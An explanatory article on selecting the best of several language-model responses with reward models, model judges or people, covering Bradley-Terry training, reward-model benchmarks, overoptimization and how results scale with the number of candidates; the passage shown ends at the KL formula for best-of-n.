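# Selecting the best of several language model responses with a reward model or human judges

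## What it means to select the best of several responses

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. A program sends the same prompt to the model n times, collects a score for each response and returns the one with the highest score. Papers also call the method reranking or rejection sampling. The scores can come from a reward model (a neural network trained on human preferences to assign a number to a prompt and response), a model judge (a general language model instructed to grade or compare responses in words), or people who read the responses.

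Selection is possible because a language model generates each response partly by chance, so its responses to the same prompt can differ. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the response. How much the responses differ depends on a setting called the temperature. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, and n runs produce nearly identical responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a response as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt.

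The sampled responses differ in quality as well as wording. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft Research report, treats repeated samples from one model as a measure of its reliability and a sign of unused ability. If aggregating several sampled answers improves the result, at least one sample took a correct path, and a better method of checking could find such a path more often.

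### Four candidates and two scorers

Suppose a user asks: "My train leaves at 14:50. The ride to the station takes 35 minutes and I want to be there 10 minutes early. When should I leave home?" The right answer is 14:05. The language model that supplies the responses is the base model (theoretical papers often write "reference policy"), and each of its responses is a candidate. With n = 4 the procedure runs as follows:

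1. Sample four candidates from the base model, independently and at a temperature above zero.
2. Compute a score for each candidate from the prompt and the response.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the other three.

Given a prompt x, candidates y₁ to yₙ and a scoring function r̂, best-of-n returns the yᵢ with the largest r̂(x, yᵢ). This takes only a few lines of code. The example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) samples 16 candidates at a temperature of 0.8, scores them and picks the one with the highest score. Some selectors compare all the candidates at once instead of scoring each separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an NVIDIA language model, describes training the model to look at several solutions together and identify the best.

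Here are four candidates for the train question, with the scores that two different scorers might give them. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Response | True reward | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Leave at 14:05. That covers the ride and leaves ten minutes at the station." | 9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| B | "Leave at 14:15." | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | "Leave at 14:15. Check live traffic before you set off, keep your ticket handy, and have a wonderful trip!" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
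| D | "That depends on traffic, so leave in good time." | 4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The true reward is the quality that the user cares about, shown here as a grade out of 10 from someone who has done the calculation. B leaves out the ten minutes. C makes the same mistake and gets the lowest grade because it adds advice that makes the answer seem trustworthy. D is useless, but it gets a higher grade than C because it doesn't mislead the user.

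A real system has no column for the true reward. Liu and colleagues define the reward as an unobserved quality that people's choices between responses reveal only indirectly. The system instead selects responses using a score called a proxy reward. Both scorers in the table are proxies for the same true reward.

Scorer 1 gives its highest score to A, and the user catches the train. Scorer 2 gives too much credit for length and warmth, so the user gets C, the worst of the four. A candidate picked at random would have averaged 4.5, so generating four responses and selecting with Scorer 2 gives a worse expected result than generating just one. Real reward models can also favor length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their reward models tended to prefer longer summaries.

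The two scorers are equally good if we simply count errors. Four candidates make six pairs, and each scorer puts three of the six in the right order. Scorer 1's mistakes are all among B, C and D, so they don't affect the selection, which depends only on the top place. Scorer 2 selects C because all three of its mistakes come from ranking C above the other candidates.

No scorer could have helped if the base model had not produced A, because best-of-n returns one candidate unchanged. It does not repair responses or merge the good parts of several.

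### Selection, training and voting

The same scores can also be used to train the model, rather than to select a response for a user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from where it started. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for this stage of training, takes its rewards from a freely available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a variant in which the reward comes from comparing each response with a fixed response by another model, Gemma 4 31B-it.

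Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it requires generating and scoring n responses to every prompt for as long as the system runs. Training on the scores takes more computation in advance, but afterwards one response per prompt is enough. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a model of 6.7 billion parameters this way (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). With best-of-n, an operator can quickly replace a bad scorer, whereas a model trained on bad scores has to be trained again.

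Majority voting also starts from n responses, but it needs no scorer. The program takes the final answer from each response and returns the most common one, a method that papers call self-consistency. On the train question, 14:15 gets two votes and 14:05 gets one, so the vote returns the wrong time even though the right one was among the candidates. VentureBeat's *Less is more* also notes that the most common answer to a complex problem may not be correct. Voting also requires answers that can match, so it can't choose among ten letters of complaint that all differ.

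Selection can in principle find a correct answer even when only one candidate contains it. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, study selection as "sampling-based search", in which a model generates many candidates and then typically checks each one for correctness. In their minimal version, the same model generates and checks the candidates, and its results keep improving with more sampling and checking.

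According to *Reasoning & test-time compute*, an online chapter on sampling, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1 scored 74% on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, with one sample per problem. Its score rose to 83% with a consensus of 64 samples and to 93% with reranking of 1,000 samples. The difference between the last two scores does not isolate the effect of selecting over voting, since the reranker had more than fifteen times as many candidates.

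### What people use selection for

The most visible use is choosing what a user gets. OpenAI added it to Codex, its coding agent, in June 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task* that Codex could generate several solutions to one task at the same time and let the user choose. OpenAI's documentation for the command-line version, *Codex CLI features*, describes an option called "best-of-N" for one to four such attempts. Here a person makes the selection and has to read up to four programs to pick one.

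In version 2.2, released in December 2025, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, began using a model to judge solutions when several agents have finished the same task. The judge evaluates all the solutions, marks a winner and adds a comment explaining the choice. Cursor told a user that the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the surrounding code to confirm that the solution is correct, but does not specifically optimize for code size, style, architecture or cost. For a programmer who cares about those things, the judge's criterion is a proxy that differs from the true reward. Several users asked for a judge that would instead combine the best parts of each attempt.

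Developers also select responses to train another model on, rather than to show to users. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another NVIDIA report, did this for the chat portion of its training data. It took prompts from public collections of conversations, sampled several responses to each from GLM-5, another developer's model, and used a reward model to keep the best. A language model then played the user and continued the conversation. In some examples, the developers put weaker responses in the earlier turns and trained only on the final one, so that the new model would learn to give a good answer after a poor one.

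The scorer in such a pipeline does not have to predict preferences. *RubricHub* (2026) collects candidates from several models and scores each against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, as a fraction of the maximum. *RubricHub* discards candidates below a threshold and adds the highest-scoring of the rest to the training set. The threshold matters because the best of n responses can still be bad, and a training set does not need an answer to every prompt. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* selected programs for graphics processors by measurement alone, discarding candidates that failed to compile or gave wrong numbers and keeping the fastest of the rest. Speed and correct output are close to what the user of such a program wants, so the proxy is much closer to the true reward there than it is for chat.

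A third group selects responses to produce preference data, the comparisons that reward models learn from. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the common practice, in which a base model produces N candidates and a human annotator, a reward model or a model judge identifies the best. The best response is then paired with a rejected one, either the worst or a random one of the others. When N = 2, this is the ordinary comparison of two responses.

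A larger N yields a better chosen response, but Pukdee and colleagues show that it does not always yield better data. It widens the quality gap between the two responses in a pair, which makes each comparison more informative. However, it also leaves few comparisons among middling responses, so the reward model learns less about how to order those. They recommend a larger N when labels are the main constraint and a smaller N when generating responses is. Their theory assumes that the chosen response really is the best candidate. When a reward model makes the choice, its mistakes enter the data as preferences, and the next reward model learns them.

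### From Reddit summaries to parallel agents

Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trace their reward models to "learning to rank", a field that had used explicit ratings and clicks to order search results. In 2020 they applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled summaries from several models, paid labelers to pick the better one in each pair, and trained a reward model to predict the picks. Their main aim was reinforcement learning, but they also used best-of-n as a simple way to compare scorers. They selected summaries with their reward models and, separately, with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. As n grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a substantially lower level of human preference, than selection by the reward models.

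Other groups soon used selection simply to get better answers. Pukdee and colleagues list two OpenAI projects from 2021 among the early examples. One worked on school mathematics problems, and the other, WebGPT, answered questions using a web browser. Because selection required generating n responses for every answer, researchers then looked for ways to avoid the extra computation. By 2023, Meta and others were training models on best-of-n outputs so that a single sample would be nearly as good as the selected one.

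Interest in sampling many responses returned with reasoning models and coding agents, where a correct solution can justify many attempts. Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement in May 2025 gave two sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. With one attempt per problem, Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7%. For the second set, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The results rose to 79.4% and 80.2%. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* objected that users had no access to the version behind the higher scores. The figures also do not separate the effect of the tests from that of the scoring model.

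We can judge the scoring model's contribution only if we know how often it picked a working solution when there was one to pick. The same is true of any selector, human or machine. We also need to know how the results change as n grows. A larger n favours high scores more strongly, and a thousand candidates are more likely than four to include one like C, which scores well because of a flaw in the scorer. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

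## How a reward model scores responses and how well it picks

Most reward models are language models with a new last layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the network's internal representation of a text into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace it with a layer that turns the same representation into a single number, a construction that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe as typical. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from predicting text, so training only has to teach it which responses people prefer. The recipe has four steps:

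1. Show people a prompt with two responses and record which one they pick. A model judge can also make the picks.
2. Take a trained language model and replace its output layer. The new layer starts with random weights.
3. Run the model on the prompt with each response in turn, which gives two scores.
4. Compute a loss from the gap between the scores, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and go on to the next comparison.

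Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that could already write summaries, and they used a loss that is now standard:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the response the labeler preferred, y₂ is the one the labeler rejected, and r is the score. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and it keeps growing as the rejected response scores further above the preferred one.

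### From a gap in scores to a probability

The loss comes from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use it in this form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The reward model gives each response a single score and predicts the probability that a person picks one response over another from the difference between their scores alone. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so reducing the loss makes the observed choices more probable under the model.

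| Gap in scores | Chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response | Loss if the person does | Loss if the person doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose a labeler compares candidates A and C from the train question and picks A, which has the right time. Scorer 1 gave them 2.1 and 0.9. The gap of 1.2 means a 77% chance that A is picked, and the loss is 0.26. Scorer 2 gave them 1.2 and 1.9, which means a 33% chance for A and a loss of 1.10. The comparison also changes Scorer 2 more, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to C, which is 0.67 for Scorer 2 and 0.23 for Scorer 1. A model therefore changes little when trained on pairs it already orders correctly and with confidence.

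The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption about how consistent preferences are. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model adds the two score gaps and predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real labelers may be less consistent. They might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no three scores can represent that cycle. The model also combines the preferences of people who want different things. If half of the labelers always choose the technical explanation and half always choose the plain one, the best fit gives both explanations the same score, even though no labeler is indifferent.

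### Why scores are comparable only within a prompt

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to the train question wouldn't change the loss, so the reward model can't learn from comparisons how high the scores for a prompt should be. If a response to the train question scores 2.1 and a poem written for another prompt scores 1.5, that doesn't show that the language model did better on the train question.

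Best-of-n is safe from this problem because it compares only candidates for the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed score is not, since the cut-off could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. That gives the scale a readable zero point, but it moves all scores by the same amount and leaves any offsets between prompts in place. Scores from different reward models are not comparable either. When Malik and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models favor text from the language model they grew out of, they first converted all scores to ranks within each prompt. (They found a slight lean of this kind.)

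Even the size of the gap between two scores is less certain than it looks. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the philosophical point that if we can access the reward only through comparisons, it is unclear whether any true number exists beyond the order. Under Bradley-Terry, the size of a gap depends on how often labelers pick the lower-scoring response, which is about once in 150 comparisons at a gap of 5 and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. Few datasets could distinguish these two rates. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order gives the same result.

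### Numbers, written verdicts and step-by-step grades

A scalar reward model reads a candidate once and outputs a number. A model judge writes its assessment as text, often giving reasons before the verdict. It can rate one candidate at a time, compare two, or read all of them and name the best. A process reward model grades every step of a solution, and a rule then combines the grades into one score for the whole solution.

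*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar models with model judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. Its scalar model with 8 billion parameters picked the better response in 80.0% of pairs, against 59.8% for GPT-4o and 86.2% for the reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting. The scalar model did better than o3-mini on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) but worse on programming (78.6% to 100%). The programming result fits how the two models work, since a reasoning model can trace through a program before judging it, while a scalar model has to produce its score in a single pass. Both judges are now old, and a stronger one could change the result.

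The way a developer asks a judge for scores can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge in four ways. Two methods that read a score from the model's token probabilities ordered 67% and 61% of pairs correctly. Asking the model to consider the whole list of candidates gave 58%, and asking it to rate each candidate separately gave 44%, which is worse than chance. Ties probably explain much of this low result, because the test counts a tie as an error, and Malik and colleagues found that judges rating responses from 1 to 10 tend to give several candidates the same rating.

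Whether a model judge or a scalar model chooses better also depends on the material. Zhang and colleagues built CARB, a test with questions about ten cultures, each in a language of that culture. The scorer must find the one appropriate response among four. Model judges took seven of the top ten places. The best of them, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 76.5%, while the best scalar model averaged 73.0%. In English, a scalar model came first at 77.5%, and the large Qwen3 model scored 71.5%. The judges in such rankings are often much larger than the scalar models and have different training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing out a judgement.

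*PaTaRM* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. It compares a reward model that generates its assessment as text with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained on the same data. Each selected one of eight candidates from a small Qwen3 model. *PaTaRM* reports a 5.33% higher win rate for the generative model on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses. However, another language model decided those wins, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as a reward model that also gives its judgments as text. *C2* (2026) avoids this problem by using hard science questions with fixed answers, from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. It compares two similar judges, one of which reasons with the help of a rubric. With 16 candidates per question, the rubric raised the share of correct selections from 44.4% to 47.5%.

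*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a process reward model that estimates, at each step of a solution, the probability that the step breaks reasoning that was sound so far and the probability that it repairs an earlier error. If the reasoning was sound with probability 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.5, the probability that the reasoning is sound after that step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. The probability after the last step is the solution's score.

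Gan and colleagues tested their reward model on 500 competition mathematics problems, with candidates from six language models and n between 8 and 128. On average, a single sample was right 64.4% of the time, and the selected one 74.4%. Nearly all of that gain remained when they trained the same model only on whether each solution reached the right answer, without step-by-step labels: selection still achieved 74.2%. The step labels mattered more for locating errors within a solution, where removing them lowered the score by 9.6 points.

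Selecting responses with a conventional process reward model, trained only on step labels, lowered accuracy for one of the six language models. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 51.6% with one sample to 46.0% after selection. It belongs to a family of reasoning models that often go back and correct their mistakes. The human labels used to train the reward model stop at the first error in each solution, so its training data probably included few such corrections, and it probably gave them low scores.

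### More comparisons and larger models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on comparisons held back from training by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the whole range, data added roughly 3 points and size added 11. Their model of 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, was nearly as accurate as a single human labeler.

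Accuracy depends on both the reward model and the pairs used to test it. The same 6.7-billion-parameter model chose correctly 97.2% of the time when the alternative summary swapped the roles of the people in the story. When a person had made a small improvement to a summary, the model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time. On summaries of news articles, which it had never seen in training, it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs.

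By 2025 the public supply of comparisons had grown to tens of millions, and many of the labels came from language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them. People first checked a small set under strict rules, using search engines and language models to help. A group of language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on the result, looked for pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs for labeling. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. For the remaining millions they relied on automatic checks, such as whether the existing label agreed with the reward models.

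Larger versions of the resulting models scored higher, with diminishing returns. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the versions built on Qwen3 models scored 70.9% at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2% at 1.7 billion, 77.8% at 4 billion and 79.3% at 8 billion. The choice of starting model can matter more than all of the later steps. An 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 and trained on the same data scored 85.8%. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8%.

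More data helped only after curation. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, was enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model. The team also measured how much human labeling added in a single round. Labelers who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good response to the prompt would need brought the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, brought it to 3.2. Filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, which may be noise.

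Newer tests suggest that these gains don't extend equally to every kind of preference. RMGAP tests whether a scorer can follow what a particular prompt calls for, such as a terse legal definition or a relaxed explanation for teenagers. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 got 70.0% of pairs right and the one built on Llama got 68.0%, the reverse of their order on the seven benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that differ from user to user. The Llama-based Skywork models averaged about 67% at 1 billion parameters and 68% at 8 billion, and an older reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse in every domain than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series. None of these models was given any information about the user, which limited how much a larger size could help.

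### How good pairwise accuracy can hide bad choices

All of these accuracies are measured on pairs, but best-of-n returns only the top-scored response, so a scorer can have high accuracy and still pick badly. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs. If a scorer ranks the worst candidate first and the other 15 in perfect order, it gets only the 15 pairs that include the worst candidate wrong. Its accuracy is 87.5%, yet it returns the worst response every time. With 100 candidates, the same error would leave an accuracy of 98%.

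A less extreme scorer is also less accurate when it has to find the best of several responses than when it compares two. The best scorer in RMGAP ordered about 70% of pairs correctly but found the right response among four only 49% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. To succeed with four candidates, the scorer must place the right one above all three others. If its errors were independent, a scorer with 70% accuracy on pairs would do this 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. The actual rate is higher because errors cluster, and a scorer that handles a prompt well tends to get all three comparisons right. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a similar drop for model judges that assess the work of research agents. They were less accurate at finding the sound piece of work among several flawed ones than when there was only one flawed alternative.

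Zhou and Li conclude that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily lead to good selection. Their main results support the narrower claim that pairwise accuracy overstated how well each scorer would select. It still identified the better scorer, since the eleven scorers in those results have exactly the same order whether ranked by pairwise accuracy or by success on four candidates. We should expect pairwise accuracy to fail as a guide when scorers make different kinds of errors, as the two invented for the train question do. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, reports two measures on groups of four that would reveal such a difference. The two invented scorers tie on the share of the six pairs in the right order, but only Scorer 1 gives the best candidate the top score.

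The direction of a scorer's errors matters too. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a scorer that simply passes or fails each candidate, with the program choosing at random among those that pass. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, α the chance that a wrong candidate passes, and β the chance that a correct one fails. If at least one candidate passes, the selected response is correct with probability

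p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

Suppose a base model is right 30% of the time and two scorers each judge 90% of candidates correctly. One passes 10% of the wrong candidates and fails 10% of the correct ones. The other is stricter, passing 4% of the wrong ones and failing 24% of the correct ones. With 16 candidates, the lenient scorer returns a correct response 79% of the time and the strict one 88%. The strict scorer does better because a wrong candidate that passes can become the answer, while rejecting a correct one does little harm when there are others to choose from.

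*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy treats all wrong orderings as equally harmful, although some do no damage to the model that learns from the scores, and a few even help. Weighting the errors by their harm usually made the measure a better predictor of the trained model's quality, but in some cases the prediction remained weak.

### Whether a benchmark score predicts good selection

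RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, appeared in 2024 and consists of pairs of responses. Scores on it soon passed 90%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer tests than those scoring about 80%. Sixteen of the top 20 models were built from the same starting model or trained on very similar data, so much of the apparent progress may have come from variations on one approach.

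Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be closer to actual selection. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the scorer must give its highest score to the one correct response among four. Around 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. The prompts cover six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

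The method for identifying correct responses varies by domain. For precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u", a program checks the text. For factual accuracy, two language models have to agree, and for mathematics the team checked every item by hand. The ties domain uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer should rate every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

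Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The Llama-based Skywork model had the highest average on the leaderboard, at 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, at 79.5%. The hardest domain was precise instructions, where the same Skywork model led with 66.3% and many otherwise strong models scored around 40%.

The team tested whether the benchmark predicts selection by having 113 reward models choose from the same 16 candidates for each prompt, on seven tests of mathematics, programming, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and chat. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark average and the average quality of its selections was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters (0.87 squared) of the variation in selection quality.

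This is good evidence that the benchmark separates poor scorers from good ones, but weaker evidence that it can help choose between two good ones. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues detail, the three worst, with benchmark scores of 6, 22 and 42, achieved 21, 40 and 50 on the selection tests. Among higher-scoring models, benchmark scores match selection results less closely. A model with a benchmark score of 60.0 achieved 53.6 in selection, and one with 68.7 achieved 52.4. The candidates also came from a deliberately weak base model. With stronger base models, like those some developers use, more of the 16 responses were correct and the choice of scorer made less difference, so the team could not get a clear signal.

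The result does not carry over to training. The reward model that was best of the 17 at selecting responses produced one of the weaker language models when Malik and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning. It was built from a different language model than the one being trained, and they found that such mismatches make training results substantially worse.

A benchmark also has to test the quality that selection is meant to improve. Zhang and colleagues used 20 reward models to choose among 16 responses to questions about different cultures. The reward models' ranking on CARB, which tests cultural awareness, agreed well with the quality of their choices. Their ranking on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, agreed only weakly. M-RewardBench covers many languages, but it tests general ability, and a reward model can do well on the Thai questions without knowing much about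 Thai culture.

Evidence on personal preferences is limited. In each pair of responses in Personalized RewardBench, one meets a particular user's wishes and the other deliberately ignores them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 75.94% in any of the three domains. Ma and colleagues also ranked six scalar reward models by their benchmark scores and by their best-of-16 results. The rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two earlier tests of personal preferences.

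Two random orderings of six models would agree at least this well about one time in three, although the paper presents the agreement as strong support for the benchmark. The paper points to the narrow error margins on each model's accuracy, which is measured on about a thousand pairs per domain. Those margins make the benchmark ranking more trustworthy, but they don't make up for having only six models to correlate. Measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking look better, with 0.34 on one and 0.92 on another. But the earlier tests also got 0.66 and 0.70 on the second measure, despite having almost no rank correlation.

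Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that a benchmark should instead predict how far a reward model's scores drift from the true reward as selection gets stronger. They had 14 reward models select from up to 1,024 solutions to mathematics problems, with correctness standing in for the true reward. For each model, they plotted the proxy reward and the true reward against n, the number of solutions. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true reward curve, which is zero for a scorer that tracks the true reward perfectly. Computing this measure for one reward model takes more than 500,000 runs, so they compared 16 designs for a small test that would predict it.

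The table shows six of them, each with its r², the share of the variation in overoptimization that the test accounts for. These results are for one of two base models, and the other gave similar results with mostly lower values.

| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | What counts as success | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | Correct one scores higher | 0.03 |
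| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | Correct one scores higher | 0.18 |
| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Correct one scores higher | 0.82 |
| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one solution in different styles | Correct one beats all three | 0.21 |
| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Share of the nine pairs in the right order | 0.85 |
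| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Correct one beats all nine | 0.94 |

The top row uses the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and it barely predicts overoptimization. The correct solutions, written by people, average 219 tokens and the wrong ones, written by machine, average 407, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions and taking the wrong ones from many different models removes most of this shortcut. The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in how they count success. Requiring the correct solution to beat all nine wrong ones predicts overoptimization better than averaging over the pairs. The difference was larger with the other base model (0.80 against 0.64). This is the most direct evidence that a test should measure whether the reward model ranks the correct response first.

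These correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice, because Kim and colleagues built the tests from the same 500 problems on which they measured overoptimization. They also tried one of their designs on programming and safety with nine reward models, and it predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench did, though the relation was noisy for safety. They warn against choosing a benchmark only for its correlation with overoptimization, because the designs that correlated most closely with it were somewhat worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which reward models can affect in other ways.

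A more direct approach is to test a scorer on the candidates it will have to choose from. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested reward models for image captions this way. Retraining a reward model on checked outputs of the base model made it better at choosing among the base model's captions but less accurate on a public benchmark.

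## How the number of candidates changes the result

With one candidate, best-of-n is ordinary sampling, and the scorer has no influence on the answer. Each additional candidate gives the scorer more to choose from, so the returned response tends to have a higher score. Selection pressure, which is how strongly a procedure favors high scores, therefore grows with n.

The four candidates for the train question are enough to show the effect. For n = 2, a scorer picks the higher-scoring response in each of the six possible pairs, and the result is the average true reward of the six picks. The calculation for n = 3 is the same but uses the four possible groups of three.

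| n | Average true reward, Scorer 1 | Average true reward, Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

More candidates give better answers with Scorer 1. With Scorer 2, the answers improve slightly at n = 2 and then get worse. Answers can also get worse with real scorers when n is large. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of averaging because it gives results for every smaller n from a single pool of scored responses.

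### What an ideal scorer could achieve

If a scorer ranks responses exactly as the user would, with no ties, the response it selects from n candidates beats a fresh sample from the same base model with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple argument for this. The n candidates and the fresh sample all come from the same distribution, so each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best. The fresh sample beats the selected response only if it is the best of all n + 1.

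Ties lower this ceiling, because a tie counts as half a win. If a model gives only two answers, equally often, and one is better, the selected response can't have a win rate above 75%, however large n gets. Half of the fresh samples are also the better answer, and the selected response can at best tie with those.

The win rate measures how often the selected response is better, but not by how much. The size of the improvement depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected best of n lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. The chance that a single score is more than t standard deviations above the mean shrinks about as fast as e^(−t²/2), so among n scores we expect about n·e^(−t²/2) above that level. This number falls to one at t = √(2 log n), so the highest score should be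 near there.

The approximation is too high for practical values of n. With 1,000 candidates it gives 3.7 standard deviations, while the true average is 3.2. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a version that subtracts (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)), which lowers the estimate to 3.1. The returns diminish quickly. Going from 1 candidate to 4 raises the expected best score by 1.0 standard deviation, and going from 64 to 1,000 raises it by 0.9.

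### How far selection moves the responses

Selection makes some responses more likely to reach the user and others less likely. KL divergence summarizes this change in one number. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made a response, averaged over the responses that selection returns. The result is zero if selection changes nothing, and log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if selection doubles the probability of everything it can return. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization a procedure has done.

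For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

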